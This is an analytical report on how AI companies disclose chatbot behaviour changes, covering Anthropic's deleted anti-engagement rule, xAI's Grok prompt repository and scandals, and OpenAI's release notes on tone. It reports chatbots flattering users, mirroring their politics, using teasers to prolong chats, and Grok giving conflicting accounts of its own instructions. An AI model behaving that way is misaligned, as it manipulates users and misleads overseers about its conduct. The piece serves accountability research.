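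One possible explanation is that Anthropic saw in its own data that people sent fewer messages or came back less often while the rule was in force. If so, one would expect Anthropic to loosen other rules that keep conversations short, and in Fable 5.1 it did drop the limit on questions. One might also expect it to drop the rule on users who want to stop, which it kept. Both facts are weak evidence. Anthropic left the question limit in the Opus 5 prompt through November, and a company that cared only about retention might still keep the rule about stopping, since a chatbot that pleads with people to stay is irritating and may drive them away.

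This explanation overlaps with the one about abrupt endings. People who find a conversation cut short may not come back, so one experiment could produce both complaints and a lower return rate. The deletion would be retention-driven only if Anthropic made it because of the return rate rather than the complaints. No public evidence shows that Anthropic ran such an experiment, and Breunig presents his worst case as a guess.

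The rule may have moved to unpublished instructions. In the same update, the rules on ending abusive conversations left the published prompt, but according to the model's replies to Willison, it received them in a separate block. This is only a partial precedent, because those rules belong to a tool and fit naturally in a block for that tool, while a general rule against encouraging engagement belongs to no tool.

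The deleted rule could have moved into the reminder that Anthropic sends in long conversations, but the archive offers little evidence that it did. Sonnet 4.6 and Fable 5 had both the rule and the reminder, so Anthropic did not treat one as a substitute for the other. Breunig also worked from leaked copies that include search and memory rules missing from the published prompt, and the deleted rule was gone from the wellbeing block there too. However, he shows only selected changes, and a leaked copy of the opening instructions might not contain a reminder that arrives forty messages later. If the rule did move, Claude should still follow it on Anthropic's website but not in a test that uses only the published text.

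The irregular history in the table makes the training explanation, or some other reason specific to each model, a little more plausible than a single decision to increase engagement, but the public record does not settle why Anthropic removed the paragraph.

### A test with and without the paragraph

An outsider can at least find out what the paragraph does, because Anthropic's prompt updates do not apply to the API. Anyone who pays for API access can supply the published prompt, edit it, and compare the results. Anthropic makes a cruder comparison when it tests how Claude handles harmful requests both on its website and through the API without a system prompt.

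This example and its results are invented. A researcher writes 400 scripted conversations of three user messages each, on ordinary subjects such as poems, recipes and arguments with a landlord, with some about loneliness or grief. She runs a random half on Fable 5.1 with its published prompt, and the other half on the same model with the 81 deleted words restored at the end of the prompt's wellbeing block. No script includes a goodbye, because both prompts contain a rule on users who want to stop, which would then affect the answers.

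Two graders who don't know which version produced which conversation read Claude's last reply and mark whether it invites the person to keep talking. They first need a definition that counts "I'd love to hear how the wedding goes" but not a question Claude must ask to finish the task. The offer to match the party theme is a hard case. The researcher has to decide how to treat it before she sees any results, because otherwise she could choose the definition that gives her the answer she prefers.

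Suppose 40 of the 200 replies written without the paragraph (20%) contain an invitation, compared with 20 of the 200 written with it (10%). Could chance explain the difference?

If the paragraph had no effect, both groups would share one underlying rate, and the best estimate of it would come from all 400 conversations:

(40 + 20) / 400 = 0.15

Even with identical rates, two groups of 200 would seldom produce exactly the same number of invitations. The standard error gives the typical size of the gap that chance produces:

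√(0.15 × 0.85 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 0.036

The standard error is 3.6 percentage points, so the 10-point gap in the example is about 2.8 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about once in 200 such tests. The researcher could reasonably conclude that the paragraph reduces invitations, but not precisely by how much, since the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 3 to 17 points.

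With 50 conversations in each group and the same percentages (10 invitations against 5), the standard error doubles to 7.1 points and the gap is only 1.4 standard errors. A gap that large would occur by chance about one time in six. Two hundred conversations per group are also too few to detect a smaller effect reliably. If the rates were 20% and 15%, the gap would be about 1.3 standard errors, which the researcher could not distinguish from chance. Even if the true rates were 20% and 10%, a test with 200 per group would find a clear difference only about four times in five.

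The calculation also assumes that the 400 conversations are independent. If the researcher instead ran one opening message 200 times with each version, she would learn very little about Claude beyond how it responds to that message.

A clear result would show the paragraph's effect on Fable 5.1 under the researcher's conditions. If the gap were as large as in the example, the paragraph was not redundant, which would count against the training explanation, though Anthropic might still have believed it was redundant. If only three or four replies in each group contained an invitation, the training explanation would look much better. To check that explanation properly, the researcher would repeat the test on Fable 5, if Anthropic still offers it, to see whether the paragraph had more effect on the older model.

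She could check the same transcripts for abrupt endings by having the graders also mark whether each reply left out a next step that the person would obviously want. If replies did this more often with the paragraph in place, Breunig's best case would gain some support.

To look for a hidden copy of the rule, she could type the same scripts into Anthropic's website, with memory and web search turned off. If 10% of the website's replies contained an invitation, against 20% through the API with the published prompt, something on the website would be lowering the rate. It might be the old paragraph in a new place, or equally some other unpublished instruction that makes Claude more reserved, and she could not tell which from this test.

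None of these versions would show why Anthropic removed the paragraph. Even if the rule reduced invitations, Anthropic could have removed it because users found the chatbot cold or because they came back less often, and the transcripts would look the same either way. Tests with scripted users can't separate these explanations, because scripted users don't decide whether to return the next day.

Only Anthropic could measure that, and it could do so easily. Suppose, again with invented figures, that it gave 500,000 people the prompt with the paragraph and another 500,000 the prompt without it, and that about 40% of people normally return the next day. The standard error of the difference between the groups would be √(0.4 × 0.6 × 2/500,000), or about 0.1 of a percentage point. A rise from 40.0% to 40.3% would stand out as clearly as the ten-point gap did in the researcher's test. To detect the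 same rise, an outsider would need hundreds of thousands of real users and a record of when each one returned.

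## xAI's Grok prompts on GitHub: what the repository showed and missed

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, put Grok's prompts on GitHub in May 2025 because two prompt edits in three months had embarrassed it. Anthropic had opened its prompt archive without any such scandal.

Grok runs on its own website and apps, and as an account on X, Musk's social network, where it replies publicly when people tag it under a post. By that spring, X users were asking it to settle their arguments, according to Platformer. A bad edit to the account's prompt therefore affects public conversations within hours, and anyone can screenshot the replies.

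### Two unapproved edits

In February 2025, days after xAI released Grok 3, users found a line in its system prompt telling the model to ignore all sources that "mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, said an employee who had come from OpenAI had changed the prompt without asking anyone. xAI removed the line once people pointed it out, and Babuschkin said the system was working as it should.

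He had a point. xAI had no public prompt repository at the time, but it let Grok show its instructions, so users could read the offending line in the live product.

Removing the line did not bring back the old answers. Before the edit, Grok had named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation on X. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that Grok no longer did so in April tests, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected that xAI was steering Grok in other ways, such as through further training. When someone asked xAI to be open about those methods too, Babuschkin replied "Good point".

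On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in reply to unrelated questions. One user had asked about a picture of a dog, and another, mentioned in Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, had asked how many times HBO had renamed its streaming service. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the X account at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reproduces the company's statement, in which xAI said the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

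Grok's own answers did not clarify what had happened. In replies to some users, it claimed to have instructions to treat the genocide as real, but its reply to CNBC was that nobody had programmed it to promote the idea.

xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub along with a changelog, as *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’* reports. It also promised stricter reviews, so that no employee could change a prompt alone, and a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. The first published prompts told Grok to be "extremely skeptical". The Verge, whose report circulates as *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*, counted xAI and Anthropic as two of the only major AI companies it had checked that made their prompts public.

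The repository started too late to include the edit that had caused the trouble. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *X Reveals Grok System Prompt* complained that xAI had published a single commit with no history, so nobody could see the additions about South Africa. The closest thing to a copy was text that Grok produced when a user asked for its instructions.

### What a commit can and cannot prove

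Git, which GitHub runs on, keeps a better record than a web page. Each commit stores the changed text with a date, an author's name and usually a short message. Git also computes each commit's identifier partly from the previous commit's identifier. If xAI quietly rewrote a prompt from the previous June, every later identifier would change, and anyone with an older copy of the repository could see that the two no longer matched. GitHub users had made 500 such copies by September 2026, according to the GitHub page of SpaceXAI, xAI's current name. If Anthropic removed an entry from its web page for Claude Haiku 4.5, nothing on the page would show the removal.

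GitHub also lets anyone comment by raising an "issue" or propose new wording in a "pull request", which the owner may accept or ignore. In September 2026 the prompt repository had 66 open issues and 27 open pull requests. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a profile on a site that tracks open-source projects, describes the repository as actively updated but rates its owner's responsiveness as "Inactive".

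The author name and date on a commit don't prove who made a change or when, because Git accepts whatever the person making the commit supplies. Willison used this to backdate his history of Claude's prompts to 2024. A company can also send every commit through one account. xAI has not named the employee behind the February edit, and its statement on the May edit did not name anyone.

A commit also cannot prove that Grok receives the committed text. A Hacker News commenter raised this objection in the repository's first days, and it has held up. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* (July 2025), Willison described xAI's updates to the repository as manual and urged the company to automate them, so that each new prompt would appear on GitHub as it went live. While people copy the text by hand, the public and live versions can differ. If xAI changed the live prompt at nine in the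 morning and somebody updated GitHub at five in the afternoon, the public text would be wrong for eight hours. A prompt that xAI tried on a few users and then dropped might never reach GitHub.

Even an accurate file may not contain the whole prompt. xAI publishes its prompts as Jinja templates, which are text files with blanks and conditional sections that software completes when a conversation starts. In December 2024, Willison relayed a security researcher's finding that Grok's prompt began with the user's name, X handle and location. The same template can therefore produce different instructions for different users.

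An outsider can ask the chatbot for its prompt and compare the reply with the repository, as users effectively did in February. In July 2025, a subscriber to Grok 4 Heavy, part of xAI's $300-a-month plan, tried this. Grok answered that it could not show its prompt and, when asked, confirmed that it had instructions not to. Willison first took this for a deliberate restriction. He then learned that the app might be failing to display certain formatting marks, and that a prompt someone else had extracted from Heavy might be the ordinary Grok 4 prompt, which the model could have found by searching the web. He concluded that nobody outside xAI could tell.

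Researchers still have to work from the prompt text they can get. *Don't Change My View* (2025), a study of how to detect political bias in chatbots, uses a Grok 4 prompt "as deployed by xAI" as its neutral baseline. If xAI was using a different prompt at the time, the baseline doesn't match the chatbot people were using.

### July 2025: the visible lines and the hidden ones

In June 2025, Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. In early July, xAI added two instructions to the prompt. The first told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and the second told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. According to The Decoder's summary of tests by the New York Times, the second instruction was in place by 6 July. Lucas Hansen, a programmer and cofounder of the nonprofit CivAI, told Fortune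 (2025) that xAI changed the prompt on Monday, 7 July. He said the previous version, which was two months old, had only warned Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media.

After these edits, Grok claimed that the left had been associated with more violent incidents since 2016. The Times found that by 11 July, xAI's changes had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the newspaper's questions, though its answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left.

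On 8 July, Grok went much further on X, praising Hitler and, in posts that PolitiFact quotes, linking people with Jewish surnames to "extreme leftist activism". Late that day xAI deleted the new language from the GitHub prompt, according to *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing “woke filters”*. Anyone who compared the versions would have had an obvious reason to suspect the deleted language. Two days later Willison also guessed that the two published lines had caused the problem.

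xAI gave a different explanation on 12 July. In the statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the company said that at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July it had updated "an upstream code path", meaning software that prepares text before the model sees it. The update had brought back a set of "deprecated instructions", and it stayed live for 16 hours. That would put its end at about three in the afternoon on 8 July.

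xAI said it had found the harmful lines through ablations, which are experiments that remove one part of a system at a time to see what changes. Willison (2025) preserves the wording of the three lines that xAI blamed. The first told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering. The third began "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging". According to xAI, these lines had led Grok to ignore its core values in some cases "in order to make the response engaging to the user". They had also made it reinforce whatever views the user already held, including hate speech earlier in the same thread.

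None of this was in the repository. Willison found that the line about offending people did not appear in the history of xAI's published prompts, and he later noted that the prompts xAI blamed were not the ones it had published. xAI called the instructions deprecated, so they had presumably governed the account earlier. That was either before May 2025, when the repository did not yet exist, or afterwards, in which case xAI had failed to publish a live prompt within weeks of promising to publish them all.

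xAI has not explained why it wrote the instruction to be "engaging." The reason could be that the account answers strangers in public threads, where dull replies annoy people, and xAI's statement does not indicate that anyone measured return visits. But of all the instructions xAI has acknowledged using, this one comes closest to asking a chatbot to hold people's attention, and the public learned of it only because the result was a scandal.

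The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, called it very credulous to blame a prompt update, since a prompt tweak would not push other companies' models into racism or praise for the Nazis. He mostly blamed how xAI had trained Grok. Alex Mahadevan, an AI specialist at the Poynter Institute, told PolitiFact that a single sentence can fundamentally change how these systems respond, but he also pointed out that xAI had trained Grok partly on X posts, which can be full of conspiracy theories.

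Both could be right, because a prompt can only bring out behaviour that training has left possible. Researchers could test part of this by giving several companies' models the three lines and the same hostile threads. They could not reproduce the episode exactly, because xAI disclosed only the lines it blamed, not the rest of the old instructions. xAI also did not publish the results of its own experiments.

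Another problem appeared that week in Grok 4, which xAI released on 9 July. When asked for its opinion on a controversial subject, the model sometimes searched X for Musk's posts first. The Decoder noted that the published instructions did not include this. According to xAI, quoted in Fortune (2025), the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then looked up what the company or Musk had said because it knew xAI had made it.

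The repository documented xAI's corrections well at this stage. xAI added a line telling Grok to base its responses on its own independent analysis, and Willison (2025) could link to the commit. Another commit told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity, after a search for its surname had turned up a meme in which it called itself "MechaHitler". The history also recorded xAI's later addition of the words "even when asked" to that instruction. But readers of the prompts could learn about the behaviour only from these corrections, because it had not come from a prompt.

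### The companion characters

On 14 July 2025, two days after the apology, Musk announced Companions, animated characters that subscribers can talk to. The best known is Ani, an anime-style young woman who plays the user's girlfriend. The same day, the X account techdevnotes posted what it claimed were her instructions, according to Know Your Meme's *Grok Ani AI Companion*.

In the leaked text, Ani is the user's "CRAZY IN LOVE girlfriend". The profile on TechDevNotes describes her as "extremely jealous and possessive" and places her in "a committed, codependent relationship". The reprint *xAI Ani System Prompt* gives her a small home town, a childhood dog named Dominus and a dislike of "small talk that goes nowhere". MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns* reports that the characters evolve as subscribers build a "relationship" with them, and that Ani becomes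 sexually explicit after a certain level of engagement.

A leak on X could be partly invented, and xAI does not seem to have confirmed this one. Better evidence came from xAI's website. After the July scandal, 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that the site was exposing the prompts for Ani and several other characters, including a therapist and a "crazy conspiracist". The conspiracist's prompt describes the model as believing wild theories about everything and ends with the line "Keep the human engaged by asking follow up questions when appropriate."

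xAI's instruction for this character looks designed to keep users talking. It is nearly the opposite of Anthropic's Fable 5 prompt, which told Claude never to ask anyone to keep talking. A milder reading is possible, since a character who never asks questions makes a poor conversation partner, and "when appropriate" leaves some room for judgement. The reference to codependence is harder to excuse, because the word means one person's unhealthy reliance on another.

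xAI does not appear to have published the companion prompts. On GitHub it describes the repository as holding prompts for "our Grok chat assistant" and the X account, and SourcePulse's list of the contents doesn't mention companions or personas. So the product in which xAI wrote most openly about attachment was outside the public record, and people found out about it through leaks and a badly built website.

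Publishing the prompts would have covered only part of the design. In a January 2026 risk assessment of teenagers' use of Grok, Common Sense Media (2026), an organisation that reviews media for families, found that the app sent push notifications to continue sexual scenarios. It also awarded relationship levels and "streaks", which reward repeated use and unlocked special clothing for the characters. Common Sense Media concluded that such features create dependency and unhealthy attachment. That effect is harder to check than the features themselves, which anyone with the app could see. Streaks have little purpose except to bring users back, and they would not appear in a prompt because they are part of the app's code.

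### Grok 4.1 became more agreeable

xAI released Grok 4.1 in November 2025 and promoted its emotional intelligence. The Decoder describes one of the company's examples, a reply to someone who wrote "I miss my cat so much it hurts", which showed far more empathy than earlier models had.

xAI also published less flattering test results. *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports results on a sycophancy test from Anthropic in which a user asks a factual question and suggests a wrong answer. In one example, the user asks which other element is in sodium bicarbonate and says they think it is nitrogen. Grok 4 agreed with the wrong answer on 7% of these questions. Grok 4.1 agreed on 19% when it reasoned before answering and on 23% when it answered directly, roughly triple Grok 4's rate.

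xAI doesn't state how many questions it used, but the rise is too large to be an accident of sampling unless the test was tiny. With only 200 questions per model, the gap between 7% and 19% would be about three and a half standard errors. The dishonesty rate, which xAI measured on 1,000 questions about whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, rose less, from 43% to 49% with reasoning and 46% without. The last of those increases could easily be chance.

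xAI also reports that training Grok 4.1 to be less sycophantic reduced its sycophancy, even though the measured rate rose. Both can be true if the company means that the rate would have been higher without this training. In that case, something else in the new model must have raised the rate by more than the training lowered it. The Decoder suggests that greater empathy may bring greater sycophancy. That is plausible, but xAI's figures cannot confirm it. The test also covers only agreement with factual errors, so a model could pass it and still overpraise a bad poem.

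Gizmodo tested the new Grok model by posing as a parent who wanted to stop an adult child's gender transition, and judged it very eager to please. Given the same story, ChatGPT 5.1 told the parent that it was not their place to intervene. A single invented scenario is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with xAI's own numbers.

A reader following the GitHub repository would probably have missed this change. xAI tested Grok 4.1 with the system prompt used in its products, so part of the increase could in principle have come from the prompt. But xAI says it reduces sycophancy through training, and the card lists reinforcement learning on human feedback among its post-training methods. Five months later, xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) described the method in more detail. A second language model judges how severe an undesirable behaviour is in each of the model's attempts, and xAI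 lowers the reward for that attempt accordingly, by an amount it could change without editing a prompt.

xAI has also disclosed little about which data from its own products it uses in training. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, part of an index of how much AI developers disclose, gave the company zero on this question. xAI's terms offered only general language about the content that users provide.

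xAI still deserves credit for the figure. It measured a fault in its own new product and published a result three times worse than the last one, and journalists wrote about it within days. The company kept a section on sycophancy in both SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*. The chapters on behaviour and mental health in those cards have no section on emotional attachment or on prolonging conversations, which are the subjects that the companion prompts raise. xAI also uses the word "engaging" with some ambivalence. In the Grok 4.1 card it classes persuasiveness as a "dual-use" ability, on the grounds that it makes models more engaging and also better able to manipulate people. Grok 4.1 scored zero on its persuasion test, in which one model tries to trick another into saying a codeword.

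### The repository since November 2025

xAI last updated the prompt repository on 18 November 2025, the day after the date on the Grok 4.1 card. SpaceXAI's GitHub page still gave that date in September 2026, while other repositories on the same page had updates from that month. SourcePulse's check in May 2026 agrees, as it put the last commit six months earlier.

On 20 November, The Verge reported that Grok had been praising Musk extravagantly, calling him as smart as Leonardo da Vinci and fitter than LeBron James. VentureBeat reported that users who put Bill Gates's name into the same prompts often got much harsher answers. If xAI changed a prompt in response, it did not record the change on GitHub.

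In January 2026, during an outcry over sexualised images that Grok had made of women and children, reporters read the safety instructions in the repository, which xAI had last updated two months earlier. According to Ars Technica's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have “good intent”*, the instructions put a ban on sexual content involving children above all other rules. But they also told Grok to "assume good intent", and that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean that a person was underage. The repository let outsiders criticise the exact wording, but they could not be certain that Grok was still using it.

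The repository's files cover the Grok 3 and Grok 4 generations of the chat assistant, the account on X, a search feature called DeepSearch and a button that explains posts. xAI, which SpaceX bought in February 2026, has released Grok 4.20, 4.3, 4.5 and 4.6 since the last commit, but the repository doesn't show what instructions any of them received. People who want a newer prompt have to rely on collections such as *System Prompts Leaks*, which gathers prompts extracted from live products and includes one for Grok 4.2. Nobody outside xAI can compare those copies with an official text.

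xAI still publishes some material on GitHub. In July 2026 it released the code of Grok Build, its programming assistant, after researchers found that the tool was uploading users' files to xAI's cloud storage. *xAI a publié le code source de l'agent de codage IA*, a French report, notes that the code arrived as a single commit with no history. xAI had opened the prompt repository in the same way after the May 2025 incident. Both times it published a current version under pressure and kept private the earlier versions that people were complaining about.

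xAI's repository was still public in April 2026, when Willison wrote that Anthropic was the only major AI lab to publish the prompts for its chat products. His claim was literally wrong, and he had relied on the repository himself the previous summer. But xAI had made no commits for five months and had just released Grok 4.20, so the claim fits the dates if it refers only to labs publishing current prompts.

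During that gap, Grok's behaviour went on changing. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) ran the same conversations about abortion with Grok 3 in early February 2026 and with Grok 4.3 in July, using simulated users with different political identities. Grok 3 took a position in at most 8% of its answers to the first question and to the first message pressing it for a view. Grok 4.3 took positions from the first question, including for 34% of strongly liberal users. When the conversation turned to gun control, Grok 4.3's answers also mirrored the identity the user had shown on abortion, which no other system in the study did.

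A chatbot could please many people by working out which side they are on and agreeing with them on the next question. The study could not establish whether xAI intended the change or whether it was a side effect of other training decisions. Grok 3 is no longer available to query, so nobody can repeat the comparison.

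## Release notes for model updates: what they record

Release notes can record changes made through training, which a prompt archive can't. If OpenAI trains ChatGPT to flatter people less, the system prompt may stay the same, but the company can still publish a dated sentence about the change. However, release notes give readers no text to compare. OpenAI's January 2026 note on making GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational would have read the same whether the company had added one adjective to the system prompt or rewritten a page.

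### What the companies announce

OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* cover the product, and its *Model Release Notes* cover the models. Anthropic has one list for the Claude apps, which includes model launches. The table counts entries dated 1 July to 30 October 2026 by main subject. New plans, payment methods and retired features count as features, and model launches and retirements count under models and capability. The figures for the *Model Release Notes* come from Releasebot's copy.

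| List | Features, plans and settings | Models and capability | Tone or style | Behaviour specification | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT release notes | 86 | 12 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Model Release Notes (OpenAI) | 0 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Claude apps release notes | 15 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 21 |

Another person sorting the same entries would get slightly different counts, because several entries cover more than one subject and OpenAI put one model launch in both of its lists, but the proportions would hardly change. Most of what OpenAI announces is minor, such as sticker packs, MoMo payments in Vietnam, and a Snake game that some people see while an image generates.

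Both entries on tone in the ChatGPT release notes also report other changes. On 6 July, OpenAI introduced a new fallback model that "calibrates tone" better and has fewer factual problems. On 6 August, it announced an updated GPT-5.6 Sol with more reliable facts, "more focused answers" and a slider for thinking time. OpenAI published a longer post about the August update, *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). Its Japanese edition, *ChatGPT の GPT‑5.6 Sol を改善し、無料ユーザーの利用機会を拡大* (2026), adds that the model offers a useful correction where merely agreeing would not help the user. The release note does not mention this change to sycophancy.

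The clearest tone change of the period, a 29 October update that made GPT-6 less flattering, appears in the Model Release Notes. A day later, the only entry for that date in the ChatGPT release notes was about larger usage allowances, so anyone who checked only those notes would have missed the change.

Anthropic published more than 80 entries for the Claude apps between 1 August 2025 and 12 November 2026, and none reports a change of tone. The closest is the launch note that calls Opus 5 "a thoughtful and proactive model". When Anthropic removed Opus 4 and 4.1 from the apps in January 2026, it referred users to an article titled "Adapting to new model personas after deprecations", so it evidently expected them to notice a different personality. The notes also omit Anthropic's revisions to the Opus 5 system prompt on 30 October and 9 November. Anyone tracking changes in Claude's manner has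 to use the dated system prompts instead.

### Five questions for a note about tone

A useful note on tone would state five things: what changed, in which layer, for whom, on what evidence, and for what goal. OpenAI's note of 3 October 2025 on people in distress comes close, lacking only figures. OpenAI wrote that it had trained GPT-5 Instant to detect signs of distress more accurately, that mental health experts had guided the work, and that the model now performed as well as the slower GPT-5 Thinking on such conversations. It also explained which conversations its router would send to the updated model.

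OpenAI's notes on everyday tone contain much less. The table covers six changes. Information on the first comes from a press report of OpenAI's announcement, and information on the other five comes from OpenAI's notes.

| Change | What changed | Layer | For whom | Evidence | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Small touches such as "good question" | Not given | GPT-5 users | Complaints, and internal tests without figures | Less formal replies |
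| GPT-5.2 Instant, 22 January 2026 | More conversational | System prompt | ChatGPT users of the model | None | Smoother, more natural exchanges |
| GPT-5.2 Instant, 10 February 2026 | More measured tone | Not given | ChatGPT and API users | None | Better style and quality |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, 3 March 2026 | Fewer dead ends and caveats | New model | Users of the model | "User feedback" | Better conversational flow |
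| GPT-5.3 Instant, 16 March 2026 | Fewer teasers | Not given | Users of the model | None | Better follow-up tone |
| GPT-6, 29 October 2026 | Shorter, less flattering replies | Not given | Mainly Free, Go and signed-out users | None | None beyond the change itself |

OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer after many users complained about its tone. According to UNIAN's *OpenAI визнала проблеми з ChatGPT-5 і зробила його "теплішим та дружнішим"*, a Ukrainian news report, people used to GPT-4o's friendly manner found GPT-5 too formal and compared it to a secretary. OpenAI added phrases such as "good question" and "great start", said these were not flattery, and reported that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy over the previous version.

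That last assurance is hard to assess because OpenAI did not disclose what its tests measured. Most people would also call praise that arrives regardless of the question a mild form of flattery. But large numbers of users had openly asked for more warmth, so the change can be explained without a hidden motive. It may well have raised retention too, since people who had threatened to leave had less reason to.

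The Model Release Notes have no entry for this change, although OpenAI may have put one in its other list. According to 9to5Mac, GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025 with a promise of warmer and more natural answers. The notes don't record that launch, but they do record the model's retirement from ChatGPT the following March.

OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant twice, nineteen days apart. The first update made the model more conversational, and the second made it "more measured and grounded in tone". These changes seem to move its style in different directions. The second may have been a correction of the first, or an unrelated improvement that OpenAI had been working on for months. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the second update "Not a huge change".

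Readers can sometimes tell which layer an update changed. OpenAI released the February update in both ChatGPT and the API, where ChatGPT's system prompt does not apply, so the update probably changed the model itself. The January note names the system prompt, and the only similar entry in the Model Release Notes for 2025 and the first half of 2026 is from May 2025, when OpenAI reworded GPT-4o's system instructions so that it would call the image generator when people wanted an image.

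### Teasers at the end of a reply

On 16 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reduced "teaser-style phrasing" in GPT-5.3 Instant. Its examples were "If you want…", "You'll never believe…" and "I can tell you these three things that…".

"If you want, I can shorten the second verse" is an ordinary offer, and the person with the wedding poem might welcome it. But a chatbot that says "There's one line in your poem that most guests will misunderstand. Want to know which?" is withholding something it could have included in the reply, and the user has to send another message to get it. If a company wanted to raise the number of messages per conversation, this is about the simplest habit it could encourage, but it takes up the user's time and gives them nothing extra.

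This entry is the closest thing in the notes to evidence about engagement. It says OpenAI reduced the phrasing, so some of it presumably remained. No earlier entry records when the phrasing first appeared, and OpenAI did not disclose how common it had been, what had caused it, or whether it began with GPT-5.3 Instant or an older model.

The teasers may be a side effect of a change described in the note from thirteen days earlier, in which OpenAI promised that GPT-5.3 Instant would produce fewer "dead ends" and interrupt the flow of conversation less often. By dead ends it probably meant needless refusals, but a model rewarded for avoiding them might well learn to end every reply with something to follow up. This is a guess. It is also possible that raters in post-training preferred replies that promised more, or that test users who saw teasers sent more messages and OpenAI kept the version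 that had them. The two notes are consistent with all three explanations.

Removing the teasers doesn't show that OpenAI was indifferent to retention either, since a chatbot that reads like clickbait could drive people away.

### What the October note left out

The note of 29 October 2026 is clear about which plans would get the shorter and less flattering replies, but it helps to have read an earlier entry. OpenAI refers to "GPT-6" throughout, although Free and Go users get GPT-6 Luna, while Plus and Pro users get GPT-6 Sol, which OpenAI did not change.

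On the same day, OpenAI published an addendum to the GPT-6 Luna system card. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) compared the two documents. The addendum shows that the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than GPT-5.6 Luna, the model from August. OpenAI charted the error rates but did not give the numbers in the text.

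The addendum has figures for HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health questions. Average replies fell from 3,361 to 2,970 characters, or about 12%. The main score, which OpenAI adjusts for length, fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100, and the score on the harder questions fell from 27.2 to 22.8. On a separate test of mental health conversations, the score fell from 51.73 to 48.68, with a standard error of about 0.97 points for the new version. If the older version's score is equally uncertain, the drop is a little over two standard errors of the difference, so it is probably real.

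None of this is in the release note. People on the free plan learned that ChatGPT would be briefer and flatter them less, and could reasonably have taken this as pure improvement. They could not have known from the note that they were also getting somewhat worse answers about their health. OpenAI also gave neither sample conversations nor comparative results to support its claim of reduced flattery, as the AI site Mixed, cited by Infobae, pointed out. OpenAI could easily have supplied a rate of unearned praise before and after the update, like the sycophancy rates in xAI's model cards.

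OpenAI also revised its Model Spec that day, dropping most of the detailed guidance on style, according to Releasebot's copy of the entry. Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* explains that tone should now adapt to each person's preferences. That may be a sensible design, but it leaves outsiders with a less exact public standard for judging ChatGPT's tone.

Tom's Guide also mentions that Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, sued OpenAI on 14 October. She accused the company of concealing features that made ChatGPT especially sycophantic in order to keep people, including minors, on the platform as long as possible. OpenAI's note came fifteen days later and does not mention the lawsuit. Mayes's claims are allegations, and OpenAI may have planned the update before she filed.

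### Usage figures as reasons

Some entries include a usage measure as the reason for a change. On 21 August 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would rank plugins partly by whether people keep using them after installing them, which is in effect a retention measure. On 14 September it let ChatGPT use connected health data by default without asking each time, explaining that more than 70% of Health users had already chosen this. In May 2026 it retired older models "with limited usage". When it later decided to drop its older voice modes, OpenAI wrote that voice usage had nearly doubled since it introduced its new voice model in July.

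All of these concern features or retirements. No entry on tone or personality includes a usage or retention figure, either as a reason or as a test result. OpenAI came closest in an August 2024 note on GPT-4o, where it wrote that experiments and feedback showed users tended to prefer the new version, but that it could not describe exactly how the responses differed. In February 2026 it gave a similar reason for cutting the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spends on a question, writing that users prefer faster responses and that it adjusts the setting based on ongoing experiments. It did not publish the results or explain how it measured preference. It could have asked people or observed that they sent more messages when answers came sooner.

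Several tone entries describe behaviour that could plausibly bring people back, including the August 2025 warmth change, the more conversational GPT-5.2 Instant and the smoother flow of GPT-5.3 Instant. In *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), its May announcement of a new default model, OpenAI wrote that the update would make everyday interactions "more useful and more enjoyable", with a more natural tone and better use of what people had already shared. Enjoyment is a reasonable goal for a product, and it is close to what a return rate measures.

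Neither the release notes nor a prompt's wording can show whether OpenAI chose any of these changes because more people came back. "Smoother and more natural" would accurately describe January's GPT-5.2 Instant whether OpenAI had picked the chattier version because more users returned to it or because the old one seemed stiff.

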